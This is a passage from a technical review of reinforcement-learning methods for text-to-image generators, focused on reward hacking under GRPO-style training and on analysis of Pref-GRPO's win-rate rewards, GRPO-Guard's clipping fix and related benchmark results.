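where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The extra term in the square brackets looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. Since $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ and the true velocity is $x_1-x_0$, the expression $x_t+(1-t)v$ works out to exactly $x_1$, the noise in the image. So each step removes a bit more of the estimated noise than usual and puts new noise in its place. With small steps and accurate predictions, the range of images at each noise level stays the same as before.

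Each step is now a Gaussian draw, as in DDPO, so its probability is easy to compute. The flow-matching model doesn't need to be retrained from scratch.

Liu and colleagues set the noise strength to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. With $a=0.7$, the strength is 2.1 at $t=0.9$, when the image is still mostly noise, and 0.23 at $t=0.1$, when it is nearly finished. Most of the exploration therefore happens early, before the layout is settled. In a test of rendering legible text in images, $a=0.1$ made learning slow, and raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much larger values ruined the images, so the reward fell to zero and training failed.

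Training with 10 steps instead of 40 was more than four times as fast and did not lower the final reward. Using five steps gave no consistent further gain.

### Over-saturated and dark images

Wang, Li and colleagues used this method in *Pref-GRPO* to train FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts they had generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They produced eight images per prompt in 25 steps, with $a=0.7$. All eight started from the same noise and differed only because of the noise added during those steps. This probably made the images and their scores more similar than eight independent starts would have.

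Score maximisation damaged the images with all three rewards tested. With HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the score rose quickly while the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style. Adding a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, to HPSv2 reduced the damage but did not end it. The CLIP score can penalise an image for losing content specified in the prompt, but the HPSv2 term still rewards saturated colours.

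The evidence for these failures is reward curves and sample images, but automatic quality scores such as PickScore rose slightly after the HPSv2 training. The collapse in the images seems hard to dispute, though it is less clear how general the collapse is. The training settings in the paper do not give the strength of the KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues had found that the penalty greatly affects reward hacking.

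### The illusory-advantage argument

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the way GRPO turns scores into advantages. Images generated for the same prompt often look alike, so a pointwise reward model gives them nearly equal scores. GRPO then divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, which turns a trivial gap into a large advantage that they call an "illusory advantage". As a result, training pushes the generator strongly to reproduce whatever caused the gap.

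Their derivation starts with a group of $G$ images whose rewards have mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The reward $R_i$ of image $i$ differs from the mean by $\Delta r_i = R_i-\mu_r$, and the image's advantage is $\hat A_i = \Delta r_i/\sigma_r$.

They leave out clipping and the KL penalty. What remains of the gradient is an average over images and denoising steps of the advantage times the gradient of the step's probability ratio $\rho$. Since $\sigma_r$ is the same for every image in the group, they move it to the front:

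$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_t^i\,\Delta r_i\big)\right].$$

From this they conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, so a group with nearly identical scores would produce a huge update driven by meaningless differences. They add that making the advantages smaller would only slow the process, because training would still push the generator towards unreliable score increases. They therefore want to replace the objective rather than just adjust it.

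As supporting evidence, they note that HPSv2 scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward scores do, and that the HPSv2 run failed earlier.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The algebra is correct up to the last step. The gradient does contain a factor of $1/\sigma_r$, but the distances $\Delta r_i$ shrink along with $\sigma_r$, because $\sigma_r$ is calculated from them. *Pref-GRPO* does not include the following check, which needs only the definition of the standard deviation:

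$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i^2=\frac{\sum_i \Delta r_i^2}{\sigma_r^2}=\frac{G\,\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2}=G.$$

The squared advantages of eight images therefore add up to 8, however close the scores are. The small constant that implementers add to the denominator lowers this sum slightly, with the largest effect when scores are very close. Four images with scores of 0.2800, 0.2801, 0.2802 and 0.2803 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as four images with scores of 0.25, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28. No image in a group of eight can have an advantage above $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65.

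This also limits the update. If $g_i$ is the gradient of image $i$'s probability ratios, averaged over its denoising steps, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left\|\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i\,g_i\right\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\sigma_r$ at all. A tiny standard deviation cannot make the update explode.

The comparison between HPSv2 and UnifiedReward has a related weakness. HPSv2 scores are around 0.3 and UnifiedReward scores around 3, so a difference in raw variance may reflect the units more than the models. Multiplying every HPSv2 score by 100 would raise the variance 10,000-fold but leave every advantage unchanged. The share of variation within a group that reflects real quality could matter, but raw variance does not measure it.

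Still, the argument contains something true. Without the division, a group whose scores differ by 0.0001 would have a hundredth of the influence of a group whose scores differ by 0.01. With the division, both have the same influence. If the differences in the first group are meaningless, the generator learns as much from them as from real differences in the second. (If the reward model is merely cautious, and the small gaps do track quality, the division helps.)

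Without the division, training would probably also slow down on its own. As training makes a generator's images more alike, the gaps between their scores should shrink, so updates based on raw score differences would become weaker and weaker. The division restores them to full strength every time.

### Random errors and consistent biases

Whether equal influence does harm depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Noise and bias behave very differently over a long training run, but Wang, Li and colleagues mostly treat them together, as errors that get amplified.

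If the scores in a group differ only by random errors unrelated to the images, the expected update is zero. Such errors partly cancel, like the noise that researchers added to the scores for Diffusion LAIR, while a consistent bias adds up.

Suppose each group contributes a random push of size 1 towards or away from saturation, plus a consistent push of 0.05 towards it. After 100 groups, the random pushes typically add up to about 10 and the consistent pushes to 5, so the noise still hides the bias. After 10,000 groups, the random pushes add up to about 100 and the consistent pushes to 500. This is a simplification, since noisy updates waste training and can damage a network, but it shows why a weak preference in the reward model can eventually dominate.

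HPSv2 always gives the same image the same score, so its errors are deterministic. They still act like noise if they depend on details that the generator cannot reproduce across prompts, but act like bias if they follow a trait such as saturation, which the generator can add to almost any picture.

The failures in FLUX.1-dev look like bias. Training on HPSv2 made images saturated across many prompts, and training on UnifiedReward made them dark. Random errors would be unlikely to produce one recognisable style, let alone a different style for each reward model. In another experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with a pairwise judge and flipped 10% of its decisions at random. The results were only slightly worse, which fits the idea that random errors are fairly harmless but doesn't show what the same training would produce with a judge that always favoured darker images.

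The small-differences explanation is more convincing as an account of how GRPO amplifies a bias. In a hypothetical example, quality and saturation are unrelated within each of two groups of images. In the first group, differences in quality spread the scores by a standard deviation of 0.010, and a bias towards saturation contributes a further 0.001. In the second, the images are nearly equal in quality, so quality contributes only 0.0005, while saturation still contributes 0.001.

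If training used the raw differences, the two groups together would push towards saturation about 19% as hard as towards quality. Dividing each group's differences by their standard deviation raises that to about 69%, because the second group, where the ranking depends mostly on saturation, then counts as much as the first. The division can therefore make a bias considerably worse, but it does not create the bias, since a generator trained on the raw differences would still be pushed steadily towards saturation.

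### Hacking without trivial gaps

Reward hacking also happens when the score gaps are meaningful. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards that a program calculates by detecting objects. For a prompt asking for four giraffes, an image with four gets 1 for counting and an image with three gets 0.75, so the gap reflects a missing giraffe.

Without a KL penalty, the generator's accuracy on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%, but its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 on a separate set of prompts. With a well-chosen penalty, accuracy was again 95% and DeQA was 4.01. The reward measured almost nothing about the image except the objects, so only the penalty kept the rest from deteriorating. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty does more than early stopping would, since the generator still reaches the high reward but takes longer.

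In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for such failures. They argue that clipping in flow-matching models hardly ever restrains the update for an image with a positive advantage.

Their reasoning starts from the Gaussian steps that Flow-GRPO introduced. Let $d$ be the difference between the mean of a step under the old generator and under the updated one. The logarithm of the step's probability ratio is

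$$\log\rho=-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}-\frac{d\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt h}.$$

The second term averages to zero over the random noise $z$. The first is negative whenever the generator has changed, so it pulls the typical ratio below 1. As a result, the ratio rarely reaches the upper limit, even for steps that have become too likely and that training should restrain. Wang, Liang and colleagues measured this in Flow-GRPO and found that no steps crossed the upper limit. Many crossed the lower limit, but only at the final denoising step.

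Their correction adds the negative term back and rescales the result so that ratios at different noise levels are comparable. It also reduces the variation in gradient size between denoising steps from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold. GRPO-Guard still divides by the group's standard deviation.

They tested it without a KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and on FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, a similar method. To detect hacking, they averaged the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores and set the untrained generator's result to 1.00.

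| Generator | Training reward | Quality with ordinary clipping | Quality with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Text rendering | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The training rewards were within 0.01 of each other on the GenEval and text tasks, so GRPO-Guard did not simply learn less. People who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred its results on both tasks, for image quality and overall. GRPO-Guard reduced serious failures that occurred with ordinary clipping. FLUX.1-dev had produced images covered in horizontal and vertical stripes, and on the text task, lettering had gradually taken over Stable Diffusion's images.

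Some of the improvement may come from the learning rate, which the researchers set lower for GRPO-Guard than for the methods they compared it with. The average score from three reward models is also a weak test of quality, because it rose well above 1.00 in the ordinary PickScore run even though sample images from that run show distorted bodies and almost the same face for every random seed.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the illusory-advantage account. If dividing by a small standard deviation were the main cause of reward hacking, a method that keeps the division should not help this much. But most of the results in the table are for rewards that check objects or text, and none of the runs trained on HPSv2 or UnifiedReward. Wang, Liang and colleagues accept that clipping, even when it works, cannot remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

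### Different rewards, different artefacts

Hong and colleagues studied those flaws directly. In January 2026 they reported experiments on two sizes of Janus-Pro. They trained it on HPSv2, on the object detector Grounding DINO, on a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Training Janus-Pro with HPSv2 produced the garish colours that also appeared in FLUX.1-dev, even though the two models work quite differently. The object detector and the prompt-matching model led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre, and the images became less varied and less realistic. Training generally improved the scores that measured something similar to the reward and lowered the others. Combining HPSv2 with the object detector gave steadier results but did not remove the over-saturation. Adding CLIP had likewise only partly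 helped FLUX.1-dev.

Under every reward, the generator drew malformed objects and bodies, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the reward models could not detect these faults. On their 202 pairs of clean and defective images, HPSv2 was close to chance. UnifiedReward scored the clean image higher in 86 pairs, the defective one higher in 24, and the two equally in the other 92. The object detector gave both images equal scores in 143 pairs.

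These blind spots differ from a bias towards saturated images. A reward model that gives a defective image and a sound one the same score pushes the generator neither towards the defect nor away from it, so training can damage the anatomy while improving something else. Exact ties still contribute nothing after normalisation, because dividing a difference of zero leaves it at zero.

To fix this, the researchers made another pointwise score, which they call ArtifactReward. They used about 200 labelled images to find a written instruction that made Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, good at spotting artefacts. The score is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains artefacts. The clean image scored higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

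They then added this score to the existing rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. GPT-4o rated the images on a benchmark called WISE, with these results for the HPSv2 runs:

| Generator | Reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None (before training) | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | None (before training) | 0.547 | 0.553 |
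| Janus-Pro 7B | HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

In the larger model, training on HPSv2 alone made the images less realistic, but adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than they were before training. Aesthetics ratings were lower, which may be partly because the colours were less exaggerated. Adding ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards also improved realism. So changing what the scores reward can reduce hacking without switching to pairwise comparisons, although a generator trained for longer might develop faults that ArtifactReward also misses.

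The clearest evidence for bias comes from an experiment that changed only the reward model. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, on the theory that a network able to generate images has already learned much of what it needs to judge them. The reward model was trained on the same mix of human preferences as HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 that uses a vision-language model. The researchers then trained two copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, one on each reward, and kept the prompts, the group size of 16, the KL penalty and the other optimisation settings the same.

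Both runs ended in reward hacking. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the images converged on a few styles. In the DiT-Reward run, the training score was still rising after ratings by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had peaked. HPSv3 also led to strong saturation and contrast, sometimes with impossible colours and shapes, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, unrequested faces and images that followed the prompt less closely. Yang and colleagues attribute these "distinct optimization biases" to the two reward models' architectures and earlier training, since the preference data were the same.

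The normalisation method was also the same, so it cannot by itself explain why one generator's colours became lurid and the other's dull, though it could have amplified both biases. The reward models also differed in how useful they were before the images deteriorated. Over 18 checkpoints, GPT-5 gave the DiT-Reward generator an average of 7.41 out of 10 and the HPSv3 generator 7.18, compared with 7.29 for the original model. Gemini 3 Flash gave them 7.02 and 6.61, compared with 6.53 for the original.

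Visible hacking began at a similar stage in both runs, and the researchers mark step 1,020 as a common reference point. The training method might therefore help determine how soon a generator starts to exploit a reward. But the researchers judged the onset by eye and had only one run for each reward model, so the similar timing could also be a coincidence.

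## Pref-GRPO: rewarding images by the share of comparisons they win

In the DiT-Reward experiment, the images still went wrong with a different reward model, but in a different way. Pref-GRPO also changes the form of the reward. A pairwise judge compares the images in a group, and each image's reward is its win rate.

### From comparisons to advantages

Wang and colleagues leave most of the GRPO loop alone. One training step goes as follows.

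1. The generator makes $G$ images for one prompt.
2. The judge looks at every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so this takes more work than giving eight scores.
3. Each image gets its win rate as its reward:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and 0 otherwise. An image that wins five of its seven comparisons has a win rate of 0.71.

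4. GRPO normalises the win rates into advantages, as it normally does with scores.

5. The generator takes the ordinary clipped update, with a KL penalty.

The judge's confidence plays no part in this. A very narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

Pref-GRPO rewards an image for winning comparisons with other images from the current generator, so a high reward becomes harder to earn as the generator improves. An image that would have won every comparison early in training may lose most of them later.

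This has an awkward consequence for anyone monitoring the training. If every pair has exactly one winner, the $G$ images share $G(G-1)/2$ wins between them, so

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\cdot\frac{G(G-1)}{2}=\frac12.$$

Developers who train on HPSv2 can monitor the average reward, but in Pref-GRPO that average stays at 0.5 whether the images improve or all turn black. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted the UnifiedReward score of Pref-GRPO's images instead, which the first version of their paper labelled as for evaluation only.

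The average training reward cannot rise, which also removes a warning sign of reward hacking. If the judge favoured dark pictures, only an outside measure or a person looking at the samples would reveal it.

### The claimed advantages

Wang and colleagues give three reasons to expect better results from win rates. Win rates spread rewards over the whole range from 0 to 1, which increases the variance within a group. Small fluctuations and biases in the scores don't change the rankings, so the generator has less to exploit. And people judge similar pictures by comparing them, so comparisons should pick up finer differences in quality.

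The larger variance has no effect by itself, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes it. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.327, so the wider spread doesn't measure how much the images differ in quality.

The first version of the paper illustrates this with a prompt for a porcelain fox and a terracotta-warrior rabbit racing on the Great Wall. HPSv2 gives the four images scores of 0.3457, 0.3530, 0.3496 and 0.3494. These scores differ by at most 0.0073, but the difference in advantage is 2.83, which Wang and colleagues call illusory. However, the win-rate advantages in the same figure run from −1.34 to +1.34, a difference of 2.68, which is nearly as large.

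The order of the images changed much more than the size of the advantages. HPSv2 ranked the second image highest, while the judge preferred the third. The third and fourth images had HPSv2 scores 0.0002 apart and advantages of +0.07 and −0.01, so training on HPSv2 would hardly have distinguished them. With win rates, their advantages were +1.34 and −0.46. Whether the larger gap helps depends on whether the third image is actually the best.

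### Eight images, scored and ranked

To separate the effect of ranking from the effect of a better judge, suppose a reward model scores eight images 0.280, 0.281, 0.282, 0.283, 0.284, 0.285, 0.286 and 0.299, and the judge ranks them in the same order. The mean score is 0.285 and the standard deviation is 0.0056.

| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
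| 0.299 | +2.49 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| 0.286 | +0.18 | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| 0.285 | 0.00 | 0.71 | +0.65 |
| 0.284 | −0.18 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| 0.283 | −0.36 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 0.282 | −0.53 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 0.281 | −0.71 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 0.280 | −0.89 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

Win rates limit the outlier's influence, whether or not it deserves its high score. If the top image scored 0.299 because the reward model overrates its lurid colours, win rates push the generator towards those colours almost 40% less strongly than scores do. But if the image really is much better than the others, the generator learns less from it than it should.

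Among the other seven images, win rates instead widen the differences in advantage. The scores 0.286 and 0.280 are only 0.006 apart, but their advantages differ by 2.62 with win rates, compared with 1.07 with scores. If such small gaps are meaningless, ranking makes the problem worse here, because it gives every step in the order the same weight.

Small errors can also do more damage. Suppose the reward model makes a slight mistake and raises the bottom image from 0.280 to 0.2811, just past its neighbour. With scores, the image's advantage moves from −0.89 to −0.73. With win rates it moves from −1.53 to −1.09, nearly three times as far. So "robust to noise" is true of large errors that leave the order alone, and false of tiny errors that change it. (A judge that sees both images may of course make fewer such errors, but then the improvement comes from the judge.)

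The limit of 1.53 also holds only if the judge's choices form a consistent ranking. Suppose one image beats all seven rivals, but the judge's choices among those seven are circular, with each winning three of its six remaining comparisons. The winner then gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and every other image gets −0.38. This is arguably the right outcome, because one image stands out and the judge cannot separate the rest. An inconsistent judge can therefore restore some of the information about gaps between images that a consistent ranking loses.

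If the judge must always name a winner, eight equally good images still receive full-size advantages. Their win counts cannot all be equal, because each image would need to win three and a half of its seven comparisons. The closest possible result gives four images four wins and the other four three wins, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. A pointwise reward model can give equal images equal scores, in which case the group contributes no reward signal. Pref-GRPO could do the same if the judge were allowed to declare ties.

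Ranking doesn't remove a consistent bias either. If the judge prefers the darker of two otherwise equal images, the darkest image in such a group wins all seven comparisons and gets +1.53. Ranking discards the strength of the judge's preference but keeps its direction, so the bias still accumulates over a long training run.

Win rates should therefore help when a reward model occasionally gives an absurdly high score, but should do little or nothing against a mild preference that applies to every group.

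### UniGenBench

Wang and colleagues tested the method on FLUX.1-dev with the same kind of setup as their score-maximising runs. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, one of their earlier models, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained on 64 Nvidia H20 processors.

The main test of Pref-GRPO was UniGenBench, a benchmark built alongside the method. It has 600 prompts on themes such as design, illustration and film, and it tests ten abilities, divided into 27 narrower ones. For grammar, for example, it tests whether the generator attaches a pronoun to the right character, gives two objects a property they should share, and leaves out whatever the prompt excludes.

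For each prompt, their program randomly draws a theme, a subject type and one to five test points. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes the prompt, with a note on how each test point appears in it. The generator under test makes four images for the prompt. Gemini examines each image separately and marks every test point as met or not met, with a written reason. The score for an ability is the percentage of its test points that the images meet, averaged over its subdivisions where it has any. The overall score is the plain average of the ten ability scores.

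The training prompts came from the same program, so Wang and colleagues treat UniGenBench as an in-domain test. This probably raises the scores of every fine-tuned generator relative to the one without fine-tuning. It should not favour Pref-GRPO over score maximisation, as long as both used the same training prompts.

The benchmark relies on Gemini's judgements, so Wang and colleagues had five human annotators check them. This supports using Gemini for questions like whether a sign carries the right words. But people did not rate the trained generators' images against each other, so the check does not show which images people would prefer.

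Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) later extended the benchmark in *UniGenBench++*, adding Chinese versions and longer versions of all the prompts, with up to ten test points each. They also trained an evaluation model so that other researchers can grade images without Gemini. They describe the grading as pointwise, which is compatible with their view that comparisons are more reliable than scores. A grader can tell from a single image whether it contains three cats, but there is no obvious scale for how good the image is.

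### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Pref-GRPO came first on every measure in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. T2I-CompBench tests how well models follow compositional prompts, for example whether they put colours and textures on the right objects. The last four columns are automatic ratings of image quality.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
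|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scores 5.84 points higher than the UnifiedReward run on UniGenBench, 3.25 points higher on GenEval and 1.65 points higher on T2I-CompBench. These scales are not directly comparable, but the prompts in GenEval and T2I-CompBench came from elsewhere, so the improvement carries over to unfamiliar prompts and is less likely to be specific to one benchmark.

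The gains vary widely across abilities. Pref-GRPO beat the UnifiedReward run by 47.13 to 34.44 on text rendering, 44.09 to 32.05 on logical reasoning, and 62.43 to 52.32 on compound prompts, which combine several concepts or features. These three abilities account for about 60% of its overall lead. It led by only 0.63 points on world knowledge and 0.84 on grammar.

This pattern suggests that the judge is the cause. A judge has to read the lettering in an image to reward it for being correct, and has to work out what the prompt implies to reward the image for logic. A model that reasons in writing is plausibly better at both. Changing from scores to win rates doesn't make a judge better at recognising correct spelling. If UnifiedReward's scores failed to distinguish a correct sign from a garbled one, ranking those scores would fail too.

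GenEval shows a similar but smaller effect. Accuracy at matching attributes to objects rose from 49.50 with UnifiedReward scores to 57.25 with Pref-GRPO, and accuracy at positioning objects rose from 21.25 to 26.00. Counting improved by less than two points. On T2I-CompBench, the score for arranging objects in two dimensions barely changed, from 28.91 to 28.93, while the score for three dimensions rose from 40.04 to 43.95.

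The gains are substantial for FLUX.1-dev, but they did not bring it level with the leading models of 2025. On the same benchmark, the open-source generators HiDream and Qwen-Image scored 71.81 and 78.81, and GPT-4o scored 92.77. FLUX.1-dev may have made many obvious mistakes that a judge from a better model family could correct.

The runs differ modestly on the automatic quality ratings. Pref-GRPO scores 0.14 higher than the UnifiedReward run on PickScore. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would correspond to people preferring the Pref-GRPO image about 53% of the time. Its 0.60 lead over the untrained generator would correspond to about 65%. These percentages are estimates, since an average score gap only roughly indicates an average preference.

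These ratings also cannot show that a generator has avoided reward hacking. The HPSv2 run raised all four, even though it produced over-saturated images. UniGenBench's style score reflected that failure, falling from 83.90 to 75.20, but it rose to 86.10 under UnifiedReward even though the images became darker.

Pref-GRPO scores 3.26 on UnifiedReward, higher than the 3.14 of the generator trained specifically to raise that score. This is surprising, because one would expect a reward-hacking generator to score higher on the reward it hacked. Wang and colleagues report that the score-maximising run raised its UnifiedReward score more quickly during training, so perhaps its early lead did not last or did not carry over to the test prompts.

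Pref-GRPO produced better images and also scored higher on UnifiedReward than the run trained to maximise that score. The score-maximising run might have done better with other settings, such as a different learning rate or KL penalty.

### Turning UnifiedReward scores into win rates

Pref-GRPO uses win rates instead of the scores used in the UnifiedReward run, and it also takes its rewards from a different model. Wang and colleagues ran a control to separate these two changes. They kept UnifiedReward's pointwise scores, counted the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner, and trained on the resulting win rates. These rewards reflect which image UnifiedReward scored higher, but not by how much.

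The first difference in the table below comes from the change of objective, and the remaining difference from the change of judge.

| Measure | UnifiedReward scores | UnifiedReward win rates | Pref-GRPO | Gain from objective | Gain from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 63.62 | 64.32 | 69.46 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| GenEval | 67.28 | 68.13 | 70.53 | 0.85 | 2.40 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
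| PickScore | 22.88 | 22.91 | 23.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| ImageReward | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Aesthetics | 6.31 | 6.35 | 6.52 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

On UniGenBench, the objective accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained, or 12%, and the new judge accounts for the other 5.14. On GenEval, the objective accounts for 0.85 of 3.25 points, or 26%. The researchers would therefore have missed most of the headline improvement if they had changed only the objective, which is the part of the method their theory covers.

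The 0.70 difference may not be real. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, and the current version of the paper lists the untrained FLUX.1-dev at 61.30 in one place and 60.97 in another. If the same untrained model's score can vary by 0.33, a difference of 0.70 between two training runs is weak evidence. The control does beat the score-maximising run on all six measures, but this adds only slight support because all six compare the same two generators and so are not independent confirmations.

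They also trained Pref-GRPO with different numbers of denoising steps, a routine setting. Going from 16 steps to 25 raised the UniGenBench score from 68.12 to 69.46. This 1.34-point increase is almost twice the effect of switching from scores to win rates. Going on to 30 steps added only 0.03. Even the 16-step version scored well above the control, so the large effect of the judge does not depend on the number of steps.

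Wang and colleagues read the control more favourably. They call its improvement over score maximisation significant, and take Pref-GRPO's further lead as confirmation that comparing images is more reliable than scoring them one at a time. The further lead shows that UnifiedReward-Think gave more useful rewards than UnifiedReward, but not that comparison was the reason. UnifiedReward-Think sees both images together, but it is also a different model with different training, and it reasons before it answers. Any of these differences could explain the 5.14 points.

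A cleaner test was possible, because UnifiedReward can either score an image or choose between two. Training once on win rates from its scores and once on win rates from its direct comparisons would keep the reward model the same and change only whether it receives the images together. If the second run did much better, the case for pairwise judges would be far stronger. Another useful run would use UnifiedReward-Think, or a model of similar ability, to score images one at a time.

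The split into 0.70 and 5.14 also assumes that the effects of the two changes add up, which they may not. A good judge might benefit more from win rates than a poor one because its ranking is more often right, or it might benefit less because its scores had fewer outliers. The control measures the value of win rates for UnifiedReward, the only reward model for which Wang and colleagues report both versions.

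### Did ranking stop the dark drift?

Wang and colleagues' sample images from the control are better evidence for the objective than the benchmark scores. They report that the dark style that had dominated the score-maximising run was noticeably weaker in the control, and take this as evidence that fitting preferences stabilises training even when the judgements come from pointwise scores.

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, already contained this argument and included the control in an appendix, so the control was not added in response to criticism of the main comparison.

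The observation deserves some weight because UniGenBench detects darkness poorly. A dark image can still contain the right number of objects in the right places and spell every word correctly. The score-maximising run improved on UniGenBench while its images got darker, so a gain of only 0.70 points does not rule out a large improvement in how the images look.

The control scored 3.20 on UnifiedReward, against 3.14 for the score-maximising run, so it seems to have earned a higher reward while darkening its images less. This counts against the explanation that its images were less dark only because it had learned less.

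The eight-image example suggests how this could happen. If UnifiedReward sometimes gave a very dark image an unusually high score, that image would dominate its group under score maximisation, and using win rates would limit its influence. But if UnifiedReward gave darker images a small, steady bonus, ranking would not remove the bias, and a longer run might still produce the same dark images. The sample images are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

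The evidence is also more limited than it needs to be. A handful of samples can mislead, especially if the researchers chose them to illustrate the effect. Average brightness is easy to compute, and plotting it over training for both runs would show whether ranking stopped the drift or only slowed it. Repeating each run with a few random seeds would show how much the drift varies by chance.

People's opinions would be more informative still. The paper's human annotators assessed Gemini's grading, but they were not asked whether they preferred the images from Pref-GRPO, the control or the score-maximising run. Diffusion-DPO had that kind of evidence in 2023, despite its limitations. Outsiders could now supply part of it, since the trained generator is publicly available on Hugging Face as *FLUX.1-dev-PrefGRPO*. A blind comparison with the original FLUX.1-dev would be cheap, but a comparison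 with the control would also require the control's weights.

### Flipped decisions and a CLIP score

The way win rates are calculated helps explain why Wang and colleagues saw so little harm when they randomly flipped 10% of the judge's decisions.

If each decision flips with probability 0.1, an image whose win rate would have been $w$ now has an expected win rate of

$$0.9\,w+0.1\,(1-w)=0.1+0.8\,w.$$

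The images keep their order on average, but the gaps between their win rates shrink by a fifth. Normalisation then reverses most of that shrinkage. In a consistently ranked group of eight images, about three of the 28 pairwise decisions flip, and the best image's typical advantage falls from 1.53 to about 1.40.

The same number of errors could be much more harmful if they favoured the same trait. Suppose the judge picks the better image in 90% of comparisons and the darker one, regardless of quality, in the remaining 10%. If quality and darkness are unrelated, each group pushes towards darkness about a ninth as hard as towards quality, and that push adds up over training. A test with this kind of error would be much more informative about reward hacking than one with random flips.

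The researchers also tried combining both approaches by adding a CLIP score to Pref-GRPO's win rates. The UniGenBench score rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 71.26, but all four quality ratings fell: UnifiedReward from 3.26 to 3.18, PickScore from 23.02 to 22.86, ImageReward from 1.44 to 1.41 and aesthetics from 6.52 to 6.44.

Pref-GRPO reports no reward hacking in the samples from the run that combined win rates with the CLIP score, and suggests that the win rates act as a regulariser on score maximisation. That may be right, but CLIP had also reduced the damage when it was combined with HPSv2, a reward that certainly needed restraining, so it is not clear which reward restrained the other. A run on the CLIP score alone would help to settle this. If that run led to hacking and the combined run did not, the difference would be due to the win rates.

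Unsurprisingly, rewarding prompt-matching more heavily improved prompt-matching and slightly reduced visual quality. This result suggests that developers could combine comparisons and scores in one reward, using comparisons for overall quality, where a scale is hard to define, and scores for properties that a model can check in a single image.

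## Keeping the scores and changing how they are normalised

If reward hacking comes from dividing a group's scores by a tiny standard deviation, developers can change the division and keep the pointwise reward model. Researchers have tried removing the divisor, replacing it with the spread of scores across a whole batch, and adding absolute scores back into the advantage.

### Two groups of four images

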